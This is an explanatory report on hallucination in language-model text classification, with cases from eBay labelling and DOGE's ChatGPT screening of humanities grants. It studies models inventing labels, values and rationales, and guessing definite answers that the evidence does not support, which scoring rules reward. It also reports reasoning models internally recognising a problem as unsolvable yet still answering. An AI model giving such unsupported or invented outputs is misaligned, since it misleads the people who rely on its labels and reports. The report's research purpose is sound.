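# Hallucination in language-model classification and its effect on decisions and findings

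## Classifying with a language model, and what counts as a hallucination

Text classification means sorting text into categories, such as marking a message as spam or not spam, a patient's notes as high or low risk, or a speech as supporting or opposing a bill. The older way to automate this is to train a statistical model on thousands of examples that people have already sorted. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, can attempt the same task from written instructions with few or no examples.

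Language models can produce statements that sound right but are false or unsupported by the text at hand. This is usually called hallucination. In a long answer, a reader may notice an invented fact. In classification, the whole output may be one word in a spreadsheet column, such as "Yes", and a reader cannot tell from that word alone whether the text supports it.

### From prompt to label

The prompt, or input to the model, contains instructions, the text to classify and a label set (the fixed list of categories the model may use). The model outputs a label (the category it assigns to the text) and often a rationale (the explanation it gives for the label).

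The online marketplace eBay sorts customers' messages and product reviews by topic. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (Kasliwal and Singh, 2026) includes eBay's prompt template. The template gives the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a role and asks for every topic that applies. It lists the topics with a definition and edge cases for each, and includes worked examples. The model must answer in JSON, a format that other software can read, with one field for the reasoning and one for the labels. For conversations between buyers and sellers, the list had 112 topics.

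A prompt can also be very short. In March 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to look for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) at the National Endowment for the Humanities. This US agency funds scholars, libraries and community organisations. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which sued over the grant cancellations that followed, has published the prompt from the court exhibits. The staff asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required an answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The prompt did not define DEI or include an option for descriptions with too little information to judge.

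The two formats differ in a detail that affects how far anyone can trust a rationale. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and each token depends on the input and on the tokens before it. Leaving out a term for the model's trained weights, Kasliwal and Singh's formula for the probability of an answer *Y* to an input *X* is

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

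In eBay's format the reasoning comes first, so it can affect the labels. In DOGE's format the "Yes" or "No" comes first, and the explanation is text that fits a label already on the page. It cannot have contributed to that label. (Models that write hidden reasoning before the visible answer blur this somewhat, but the visible explanation still comes second.)

DeBERTa, an older classifier design from 2021 that Kasliwal and Singh used for comparison, computes a separate score between 0 and 1 for each label on the list. It can pick the wrong label, but it cannot name a category that isn't on the list, and it gives no reasons. A language model receives the labels as text in its prompt, and it can write something that isn't on the list unless other software restricts its output. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently (2025)* adds that where several labels may apply, language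 models appear to predict them one at a time, with spiky probabilities, which makes their confidence in a label hard to interpret until they have written it.

### Where the label goes next

Labelling is usually one step in a decision-support pipeline, a series of steps whose result informs a decision by a person or an institution. One step extracts facts or passages from documents, another summarises them, another assigns the labels, and the last counts or ranks the labelled cases for the decision-maker. Many pipelines skip one or two of these steps.

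In the humanities case, DOGE's staff gave ChatGPT short summaries from the internet rather than looking closely at the funded projects (Schuessler, 2026, *DOGE's AI tool leads to sweeping humanities cuts*). The exhibits that ACLS published include a spreadsheet of 1,162 grant descriptions that DOGE ran through the prompt, and another that divides grants into those to cancel and those to keep. In April 2025 the government announced that it was ending more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. In May 2026 federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unconstitutional (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*).

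Each step works from the previous step's output, so a label can match its input and still be wrong about the original document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up news story in which a company's quarterly revenue is $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. In a model's summary of the story, the company exceeded expectations. If the next step sorted companies into "beat" and "missed" and received only that summary, it would answer "beat" and support the label with an accurate quotation from the summary.

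People use labels in three ways, and the same error does different damage in each. They may use a label to decide a case, such as whether to cancel a grant or call in a patient. They may use labels to estimate something about a population, such as the share of tyre reviews that mention worn tread. No single label matters much there, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out, unless the error is systematic, meaning more common in some groups or kinds of case than in others. They may also use labels to train or test another classifier. At eBay, GPT-4o labelled about 25,000 conversations and 39,000 reviews, and smaller, faster models learned from those labels. Kasliwal and Singh then scored the small models on how well they reproduced GPT-4o's labels for further cases. In such a test, a mistake that the small model learned from the large one counts as correct.

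A downstream result is anything people decide or compute from labels, such as a cancelled grant, a percentage or a newly trained classifier.

### Counting right and wrong labels

People check a classifier by comparing its output with human reference labels, which are assigned by qualified people and treated as correct. For a yes-or-no label, the comparison fits in a table with four cells. For example, a classifier might label 1,000 cases, of which 20 are truly positive, and get 95% of the positive cases and 95% of the negative cases right.

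| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Labelled negative | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels positive, here 19 of 20. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it labels negative, here 931 of 980. Both are 95%, but precision, the share of cases labelled positive that are truly positive, is only 28% (19 of 68).

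The low precision comes from the low prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly positive, which is 2% here. Five per cent of a very large group of negatives is more than 95% of a small group of positives. Writing *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *π* for prevalence:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Se \cdot \pi}{Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)}$$

If the prevalence rises to 20% and the classifier stays the same, precision rises to 83%, with 190 true alarms and 40 false ones. A precision figure from one setting therefore does not carry over to another where positive cases are rarer. Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The classifier in the table is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, while a rule that labels every case negative would be right in 980 without finding any of the positive cases.

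Research papers often report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The F1 for the table is 0.43. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the labels, so a rare label weighs as much as a common one. On eBay's conversations, the best of the small language models reached a macro-F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for DeBERTa. This gap helps explain why a company would accept a classifier that can output any text.

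None of the four cells records why a label is right or wrong. If the model correctly labels a case positive but supports the label with a quotation that appears nowhere in the text, the case is still counted among the 19 successes.

### Definitions of hallucination

According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers were the first to use the word "hallucination", for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Most later work builds on a distinction that Maynez, Narayan and colleagues drew in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They counted any part of a summary that the source document does not support as a hallucination, and called it intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the document and extrinsic if it added material from outside. One of their examples uses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of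 London. One system's summary called Goldsmith's rival, Sadiq Khan, a former London mayor, which is an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents the article's own material. Another system's summary dated the election to 2016, which is correct but still an extrinsic hallucination because the article never gives the year.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 2,500 article-summary pairs. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false as well as unsupported. Those systems and percentages are now obsolete, but the terms are still used, with some changes in meaning. Liu and colleagues give the now standard definitions, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output cannot be confirmed from it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*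 (Cossio, 2025) instead uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality, and by that definition the correct "2016" is not a hallucination.

The drift reflects a difference between faithfulness to a source and truth about the world. A true statement can be unfaithful because the source doesn't support it or because the source contradicts it. If a medical record never mentions smoking and a model enters "smoker", the patient may well smoke, but the record doesn't support the entry. Liu and colleagues give an example of contradiction, in which a model receives a passage where Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. In document classification, faithfulness normally has to come first, because whoever audits the label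 later has only the record to check it against, and a correct guess about one patient is no reason to trust a guess about another.

Definitions also differ in what the output has to match. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models (2026)* compares it with the model's training data, so a correct claim that appears anywhere in that data is not a hallucination, even if the article under test lacks it. That definition suits a study of what models learn, but it would work poorly for patient records, because a model could fill in a chart from its training data without the additions counting as hallucinations. *LAAF (2026)*, a framework for accountability in language-model applications, requires the output to be supported by the input, by documents that a search step has added to the input, or by facts about the world.

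Liu and colleagues would have each evaluator choose the standard and state it. Their definition needs a reference world *W*, which may be a document, a database or the state of a web page; a view, meaning the part of *W* that the model gets to see; and a policy *P* for conflicts, such as "the document overrides general knowledge". Given an input *x* and an output *y* that makes a set of claims *C(y)*, a truth function *T* marks each claim true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if at least one claim is false:

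$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

Under this definition, unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. In one example, a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia a population of two million, and the claim is unknown because no document mentions a population. This is a problem for classification, because a label that the text neither supports nor rules out would not count as a hallucination. One solution is to treat a label as the claim "this text shows that the case belongs to category A", which is false whenever the text does not show that.

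Sources also disagree about whether a hallucination must be stated confidently. Since 2024, NIST, the US standards institute, has used "confabulation" for confidently stated false content that may mislead users, and it notes an objection that "hallucination" ascribes human traits to machines. Its definition also covers output that diverges from the input, and invented logic or citations that seem to justify an answer. *LAAF* rejects confidence as the defining feature because a model may hedge a well-supported claim and assert an unsupported one. *LAAF*'s position is better for classification, since a label on its own expresses neither confidence nor doubt.

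*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a hallucination as an error plausible enough to pass for correct output. The definition excludes obvious errors that users can trace to a known fault of the device. Granstedt and colleagues worry that plausible errors get past the safeguards and professional instinct that catch obvious ones, so a device that makes fewer harmful errors than its predecessor could still leave patients worse off.

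The threshold depends on the user and the task. They point out that a wrong diagnosis in a summary of a patient's record will probably look right to everyone except a doctor who knows the patient's history in detail. A drawback of this approach is that the same output can be a hallucination for a patient and a plain error for a physician, so nobody can compute a hallucination rate without first specifying the audience.

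Under their definition, an output can be a hallucination whether or not it causes harm. They call a hallucination "impactful" if it worsens the device's performance and "benign" if it has no significant effect, and they warn that a benign one can become impactful when someone later uses the output in a decision about care. For example, a wrong date for a routine visit is harmless until a later step in the pipeline uses it to rank patients by time since their last visit.

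### Four forms in classification

A working definition for classifiers can draw on each of these. Hallucination is plausible model output that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. It need not sound confident or cause harm. In a pipeline, the source is the original document, even if the labelling step receives only a summary.

The most visible form of hallucination is a category outside the label set. Kasliwal and Singh counted such labels in the output of three small language models they had trained on eBay's 112 topics. Each model was tested on 39,172 cases. The models with one, four and eight billion parameters gave an invented label in 42, 54 and 100 cases respectively, or 0.11% to 0.26%. The largest model produced 29 different invented labels. Most were names like "shipping-issue" and "return-issue", which could easily be mistaken for real labels.

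A model can give an answer outside the list without inventing a label. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, since replaced, sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation. When the prompt included worked examples, 337 texts got no usable label because of the form of the answers. Some answers had "Classification:" in front of a valid label. Others were "None" or "Not Applicable", which is correct for a harmless text.

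A model can also invent the value of a field. When a pipeline extracts data before assigning a label, the model may produce a price, date or diagnosis that is not in the document. This happened with contract values in a 2025 AI review of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Such a value is plausible and has the right format, so it passes any check of format alone.

Invented quotations and rationales are harder to detect from the label, because the label may be correct. According to the SDNY Blog, which follows the federal court in Manhattan, McMahon found that DOGE relied heavily on ChatGPT to generate "DEI rationales" from cursory descriptions of grants. Whether a particular rationale was invented depends on the description ChatGPT was given. But a model that must give a reason based on a few lines of text has little else to draw on besides general associations.

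The last form is the unsupported label, a definite label given when the text shown to the model does not contain sufficient evidence for it, whether or not it is right. In the *FLARE* experiment, the model in some runs labeled a plain announcement about support for women and minorities in science as "Impersonation", a category that the prompt reserved for false credible sources. Given the text "[NAME] you too!", the same model answered that there was not enough information for any label, although the prompt had not offered that option. Declining to choose a label is called abstention.

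### Hard cases

Suppose a model labels a customer's complaint as urgent and gives as its reason a threat of legal action that the customer never made. The rest of the complaint supports the label, so the label is correct, but the reason is a hallucination. The label and the reason need to be assessed separately because they are used differently. A monthly count uses only the label, while the employee who answers the complaint may repeat the reason.

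A model can also quote a message accurately and still label it wrongly. For example, a customer writes that she nearly returned a vacuum cleaner, but a new filter fixed it. The model labels the message "return request" and quotes "nearly returned". It has invented nothing, and the message does bear on returns, but the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A program that checks quotations against the text would not catch this error.

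*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep? (2026)*, a test for models that describe images, counts a misread number as a hallucination, such as when a sign that reads "50% OFF" becomes "30% OFF". This fits the working definition because the output states a value that the source contradicts, and the wrong discount misleads anyone who acts on it, however the error arose. But if scanning software had already changed the 50 to a 30 before the model received the text, the error comes from the scanning step, not the model. And on Granstedt and colleagues' test, "5,000% OFF" would be an error but not a hallucination, because no shopper would believe it.

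A label set can also leave the model with no correct answer. The six categories in *FLARE* were all kinds of manipulation, so none of them fit a text that wasn't manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo replied "None" and "Not Applicable" to a sentence that praised Tennessee for its innovation. The experiment recorded a failure, although any answer from the list would have been false. If a model does pick a label from such a list, whoever wrote the list is to blame, but the label is still unsupported and looks like any other label at the next step. Liu and colleagues would object to calling this a hallucination, because they exclude, as errors of incentive, cases in which a model's training or prompt pushes it to answer confidently despite uncertainty.

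The test doesn't work when the category has no definition. Collins reported that, among the grants labeled as DEI, the judge singled out an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*. The question was whether the book related "at all" to DEI, which the prompt never defined, and on a loose enough reading almost any work about a minority qualifies. The judge found the prompts ill-defined and lacking in context, the Miami Herald reported, and that seems a better explanation of the label than hallucination. She also rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument".

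### Is an ordinary wrong label a hallucination?

On the broadest definitions it is. Cossio sets out one that Xu and colleagues proposed, in which a function *f* gives the sole correct output *f(s)* for every input *s*, and *h[i]* is the model after stage *i* of its training. The model hallucinates if every stage leaves at least one input that it gets wrong:

$$\forall i \in \mathbb{N},\ \exists s \in S : h_{[i]}(s) \neq f(s)$$

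Under this definition, a response that doesn't match the correct answer is a hallucination, whether or not it is plausible or invented. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) likewise counts any response outside the set of correct answers. Other surveys use looser wording to the same effect. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes content that is simply incorrect, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes answering questions incorrectly.

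There is a decent argument for counting any wrong label as a hallucination. A label is a claim about a text, so a wrong label is a false claim, and nobody can tell from the output alone whether the model invented something or misjudged the text. Granstedt and colleagues' definition leads to nearly the same result, because a wrong label from the permitted list is nearly always plausible to someone who has not read the text. One theory of why models hallucinate treats hallucination itself as a kind of classification error.

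Liu and colleagues disagree, writing that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination". They reserve the word for output that implies a false picture of the reference world, and distinguish it from bad planning, noisy labels and misplaced incentives. Two reasons support this narrower use. First, if the word covers every error, the hallucination rate is the same as the error rate. Second, different errors need different remedies. A text search will expose a quotation that is not in the document, but it won't help with a borderline complaint that two trained people would label differently. Borderline cases are also a problem for the definition from Xu and colleagues, which assumes exactly one correct output for every input.

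However, their own formula does not make this distinction, because it has no term for the cause of an error. "Return request" is a false claim about the vacuum cleaner message, so under the formula it counts as a hallucination, whatever happened inside the model.

Some work on classification uses the word "hallucination" far more narrowly. *When Do LLMs Help With Node Classification? (2025)*, which tests language models on sorting the members of a network, defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of outputs that contain an invalid label or that software cannot parse. A model that gave every case a wrong but valid label would score zero. Because definitions vary this much, two published hallucination rates may measure entirely different things, and *LAAF* gives no pooled frequency for that reason.

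From here on, this report uses a middle definition of hallucination. A wrong label is a misclassification when the text contains evidence about the category and the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. A label is a hallucination when it names a category outside the set, or when the original text doesn't give sufficient evidence for it, which includes labels that depend on an invented value. An invented value, quotation or rationale is a hallucination even if the label is correct. When the evidence is thin, two careful people will sometimes disagree about whether a label is a misclassification or a hallucination. The distinction hardly matters for a count or an estimated effect, since the 49 false alarms in the table inflate the total by 49 whatever produced them, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to catch individual errors.

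## Why models give labels that the evidence does not support

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model so that it follows instructions and gives better answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward a guess over "I don't know". Three of the four authors were affiliated with OpenAI. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

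### The Is-It-Valid problem

The argument compares writing a statement with the simpler task of judging one. A model that wrote only valid statements would give them higher probabilities than plausible errors, so anyone could use those probabilities to sort valid statements from invalid ones. If the probabilities don't separate the two well, the model must also write errors.

In the formal version, every plausible text belongs either to a set *V* of valid texts or to a set *E* of errors. The base model gives each text *x* a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in *E*. The training texts are assumed to come from a distribution *p* that contains no errors. Errors in real training data would only add to the model's errors, so the argument shows that cleaning the data would not be enough to prevent them.

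The Is-It-Valid test consists half of valid texts drawn from *p* and half of errors drawn at random from *E*. A cut-off turns the model's probabilities into a classifier: a text counts as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The share of the test that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

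Here |*V*| is the number of valid texts, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term compares the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the cut-off, a set called *T*, with the probability of the same texts in *p*:

$$\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|, \qquad T = \{x : \hat p(x) > 1/|E|\}$$

A model is calibrated when its probabilities agree with actual frequencies, and a small δ is a weak form of calibration. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the texts in *T* too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by one constant would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such simple improvements.

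The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each error above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, over twice as much. The classifier can also fail by rejecting valid texts below the cut-off. A calibrated model gives the texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as *p* does. The valid ones get at most 1/|*E*| each, so at most |*V*|/|*E*| in total, and the rest goes to errors.

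The standard example is a birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's date of birth, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. Suppose a person's birthday never occurred in the training data. A base model has learned that the answer is a date but has no reason to favour any one, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects them all, including the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Because no date is above the cut-off, δ is 0. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

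A model can memorise the birthdays that occur in its training data. To estimate how much is missing, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the data.

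### From birthdays to label sets

The general bound is useless for a true/false question. With one valid answer and one error, |*V*|/|*E*| is 1 and cancels everything the classifier's mistakes contribute. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for multiple choice, where each question has exactly one correct answer among *C* options and the model has to pick one:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\cdot \text{opt}(G)$$

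*G* is the set of all Is-It-Valid classifiers that models of a given type could yield, with any cut-off, and opt(*G*) is the lowest error rate among them. The model's error rate is at least opt(*G*) on true/false questions and at least 1.5 times opt(*G*) on questions with four options. If even the best classifier does no better than a coin toss, the bound equals the error rate of random guessing. The bound does not include the miscalibration term δ, so it also holds for post-trained models, which are often poorly calibrated.

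One illustration is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". In both cases its prediction is based only on "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time.

The same thing happens in document classification when a pipeline cuts off long documents. If two contracts have identical first pages but need different labels because of an annex that the model never receives, even a very capable model can't tell them apart. It can avoid guessing only by declining to give a label, which the multiple-choice setting doesn't allow.

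This theorem applies to picking one label from a fixed list if exactly one label is correct. It doesn't apply to eBay's topics, where several labels may be correct, or to *FLARE*'s six kinds of manipulation, where a harmless text has no correct label. The birthday argument is less relevant to labels. It applies to facts the model supplies from memory, such as a contract value or a company's history, but a label usually depends on patterns that recur across thousands of texts. The share of facts seen only once therefore doesn't indicate how often a model will misread a complaint.

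The theory also leaves out errors that nobody can recognise from the prompt and the answer alone. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones but means landlines. The same problem arises in pipelines where a model labels a summary, because the label can match the summary but contradict the original document. The theory therefore doesn't fully account for hallucination in these pipelines.

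### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *q* of being correct, answering earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better however small *q* is. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave little. The problem may be worse when another model does the grading, because *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that such judges favour longer answers and miss subtle errors.

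A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, for some threshold *t* between 0 and 1. Answering pays if

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \;\iff\; q(1-t) > (1-q)\,t \;\iff\; q > t$$

For a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2; the *Nature* version gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score. Suppose a classifier assigns 40% to the most likely of six labels and 12% to each of the others. Giving the most likely label has the better average score under right-or-wrong scoring, but leaving the case open does under a threshold of 0.75.

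Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to it as a student adjusts to the rules of an exam. They call this an open rubric. They compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
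|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the usual measure, accuracy when the prompt doesn't mention scoring, o4-mini does better than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt makes clear that both models should guess, GPT-5-mini does slightly better.

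Stating the stakes does not by itself make a model cautious enough. In February 2026 the team ran the same questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering. *I-CALM* (2026) develops the same idea for everyday use by putting the payoffs in the prompt of an unmodified model.

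### Objections to the theory

Xu and colleagues count every wrong output as a hallucination and argue that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their own bound allows a model to avoid errors if δ is large, and post-training can make it large. The reply is correct, but such a program would decline almost every question. It proves that a classifier can avoid unsupported labels, but not how many cases it would still label.

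Improving models, or letting them search, won't make every question answerable. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, some questions have no available answer, whatever the size of the model. In classification, even a perfect reader can't find evidence that a document doesn't contain.

InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) also mentions the disagreement over definitions. This disagreement doesn't affect the proofs, because *E* can be any set of errors. An analyst could put every unsupported label into *E*, including those that happen to be correct. The assumption of error-free training data would then be much harder to believe, since people who write about a text routinely infer things it doesn't state.

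Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. This matters less for a labelling pipeline, where someone writes one prompt for thousands of cases and can include a threshold. They also concede that their scheme treats all wrong answers alike. This is a limitation in classification, because missing a high-risk patient and raising a false alarm need different penalties.

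The weakest part of the theory is its claim that tests shape how models behave. The mathematics shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not that developers' pursuit of scores made any particular model guess. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a company will release a model that gives up some accuracy to avoid errors. Studies of how training affects abstention, discussed below, provide more direct evidence.

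### When the list has no room for doubt

A classification prompt can make a model guess when it would otherwise give no answer. Many label sets, like DOGE's "Yes" or "No", have no option such as "insufficient evidence".

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) compared forced and free answers in medical triage, where the task is to decide how urgently a patient needs care. An earlier benchmark had reported that language models recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergency cases, and the researchers tested how much of this depends on the answer format. They gave 60 case descriptions to three small open models and asked for either a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to emergency) or an answer in the model's own words. Two other language models converted the free answers to letters for scoring.

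Answering with letters instead of free text helped some models and hurt others. With descriptions in patients' everyday language, Gemma 3 4B got 55.0% right with letters and 71.7% in free text. The larger Gemma 3 12B did better with letters, getting 81.7% right compared with 71.7% in free text. Qwen3-8B also did better with letters, but its 6.7-point gap could easily be chance. In an earlier study of stronger models, the format mattered far more for one emergency, an asthma attack. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the right letter in 0–24% of runs but gave the right advice in 100% of free-text runs, while two Claude models showed no such drop. Requiring an answer from a fixed list can therefore make a capable model look incompetent, and we can't predict from a model's size whether it will.

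The team traced the problem with Gemma 3 4B to the layout of the answer options. In the 14 cases that the model got right only in free text, its multiple-choice answer was B, a doctor's visit within a few weeks, when the right answer was C, a visit within 24–48 hours. Reassigning the option letters raised its accuracy to 69.8%.

Some free answers had no equivalent on the list. In four cases Gemma 3 12B gave a conditional recommendation, such as emergency care if the blood pressure is above 180/120 and a same-day clinic if it is somewhat lower. A clinician judged three of the four appropriate. All four counted as correct when the judges converted them to letters, so they don't explain the gap in accuracy. But a letter alone would have omitted the condition, and a nurse who saw only "C" would not know that the answer depended on a measurement nobody had taken.

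Missing text can also lead a model to give an unsupported label. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) deleted the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. Models often made up the missing details and solved the resulting problem. A model given a truncated patient record can likewise make up details, and its label will look the same as one based on the full record.

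### The model's own idea of the category

If a prompt names a category without defining it, the model has to rely on what it learned about the word in training. Adding a definition helps less than one might expect.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models, all from 2023 to early 2025, on five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. Their plain-language account, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in an online game but isn't hate speech, because it targets no protected group.

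The models first labelled comments given only the category's name, then given its official definition, worked examples, or both. The more detailed prompts corrected only 34.8% of the initial errors. Since there were two possible labels, the models repeated the same wrong label in the remaining cases, about two thirds of the errors. When a model had reported more than 90% confidence in its wrong label, the correction rate was 20.8%. Adding the official definition raised average accuracy by only about two percentage points.

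To test whether prior ideas were responsible, the researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation came to the official definition for each collection of comments. Models whose explanation was closer to a collection's definition tended to label that collection more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 across 54 pairs of models and collections, after allowing for differences between collections). Memorising the comments gave no such advantage. The correlation supports the view that prior ideas were responsible, but does not prove it.

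The definition a model is given can considerably change how many comments it labels positive. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from another collection, the share labelled positive was 12 points too low with a narrow definition of hate speech and 13 points too high with a broad definition of gaming toxicity. A definition seems to change how readily a model labels comments toxic more than it changes which comments the model gets wrong. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, compared with 87% when there was no definition, so a user cannot tell from the confidence score that the definition is wrong.

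Some of the errors that were hard to correct may come from the labelling or the task rather than the models. One borrowed definition produced slightly higher accuracy than the official ones (82.6% against 82.0%), which suggests that the people who labelled the comments did not always follow their own rules. Errors made with very low confidence were also hard to correct. These were mostly fragments from game chats, such as "noob" or "bot", where the label depends on a conversation that the model never received. Abstaining would have been the right response, but the task allowed only two labels.

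### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer because of missing context, a false premise or some other defect. Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models on it, mostly from 2024, and measured how often each declined to answer when it should have. The rate was highest on a set of famous unknowns, where models nearly always declined, and lowest on MediQ, a set of medical questions, where they almost never did. Within the Llama family, a model with 405 billion parameters was hardly better than one with 8 billion. The scores are approximate, because a small language model classified the responses and its classifications matched human judgement 88% of the time.

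Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Two such models declined to answer 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt but ended in a definite answer, so a pipeline that stores only the final label loses that doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to decline.

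Kirichenko and colleagues also compared successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The model abstained less after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can confirm as correct. This is the best evidence for the incentive theory, because the reward has the same right-or-wrong form as the benchmarks. But for questions with missing context, which are the most similar to an incomplete document, abstention fell most sharply at an earlier stage, when the model learned from example answers. The researchers suspect that the examples contained too few incomplete questions.

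A system prompt that described when to decline made both kinds of model abstain more, with little increase in needless refusals. More recently, *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger or better-reasoning models did not consistently abstain more. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that training models to be helpful makes them refuse less, even when a question has no answer.

### Training models to abstain

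The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to fine-tune it (train it further) on examples that give "I don't know" as the answer to questions it can't answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that abstention learned this way transfers poorly from one subject to another and that other fine-tuning can erode it. A company that adapts a general model to its own label set, using only examples with a definite label, may therefore make the model less likely to abstain.

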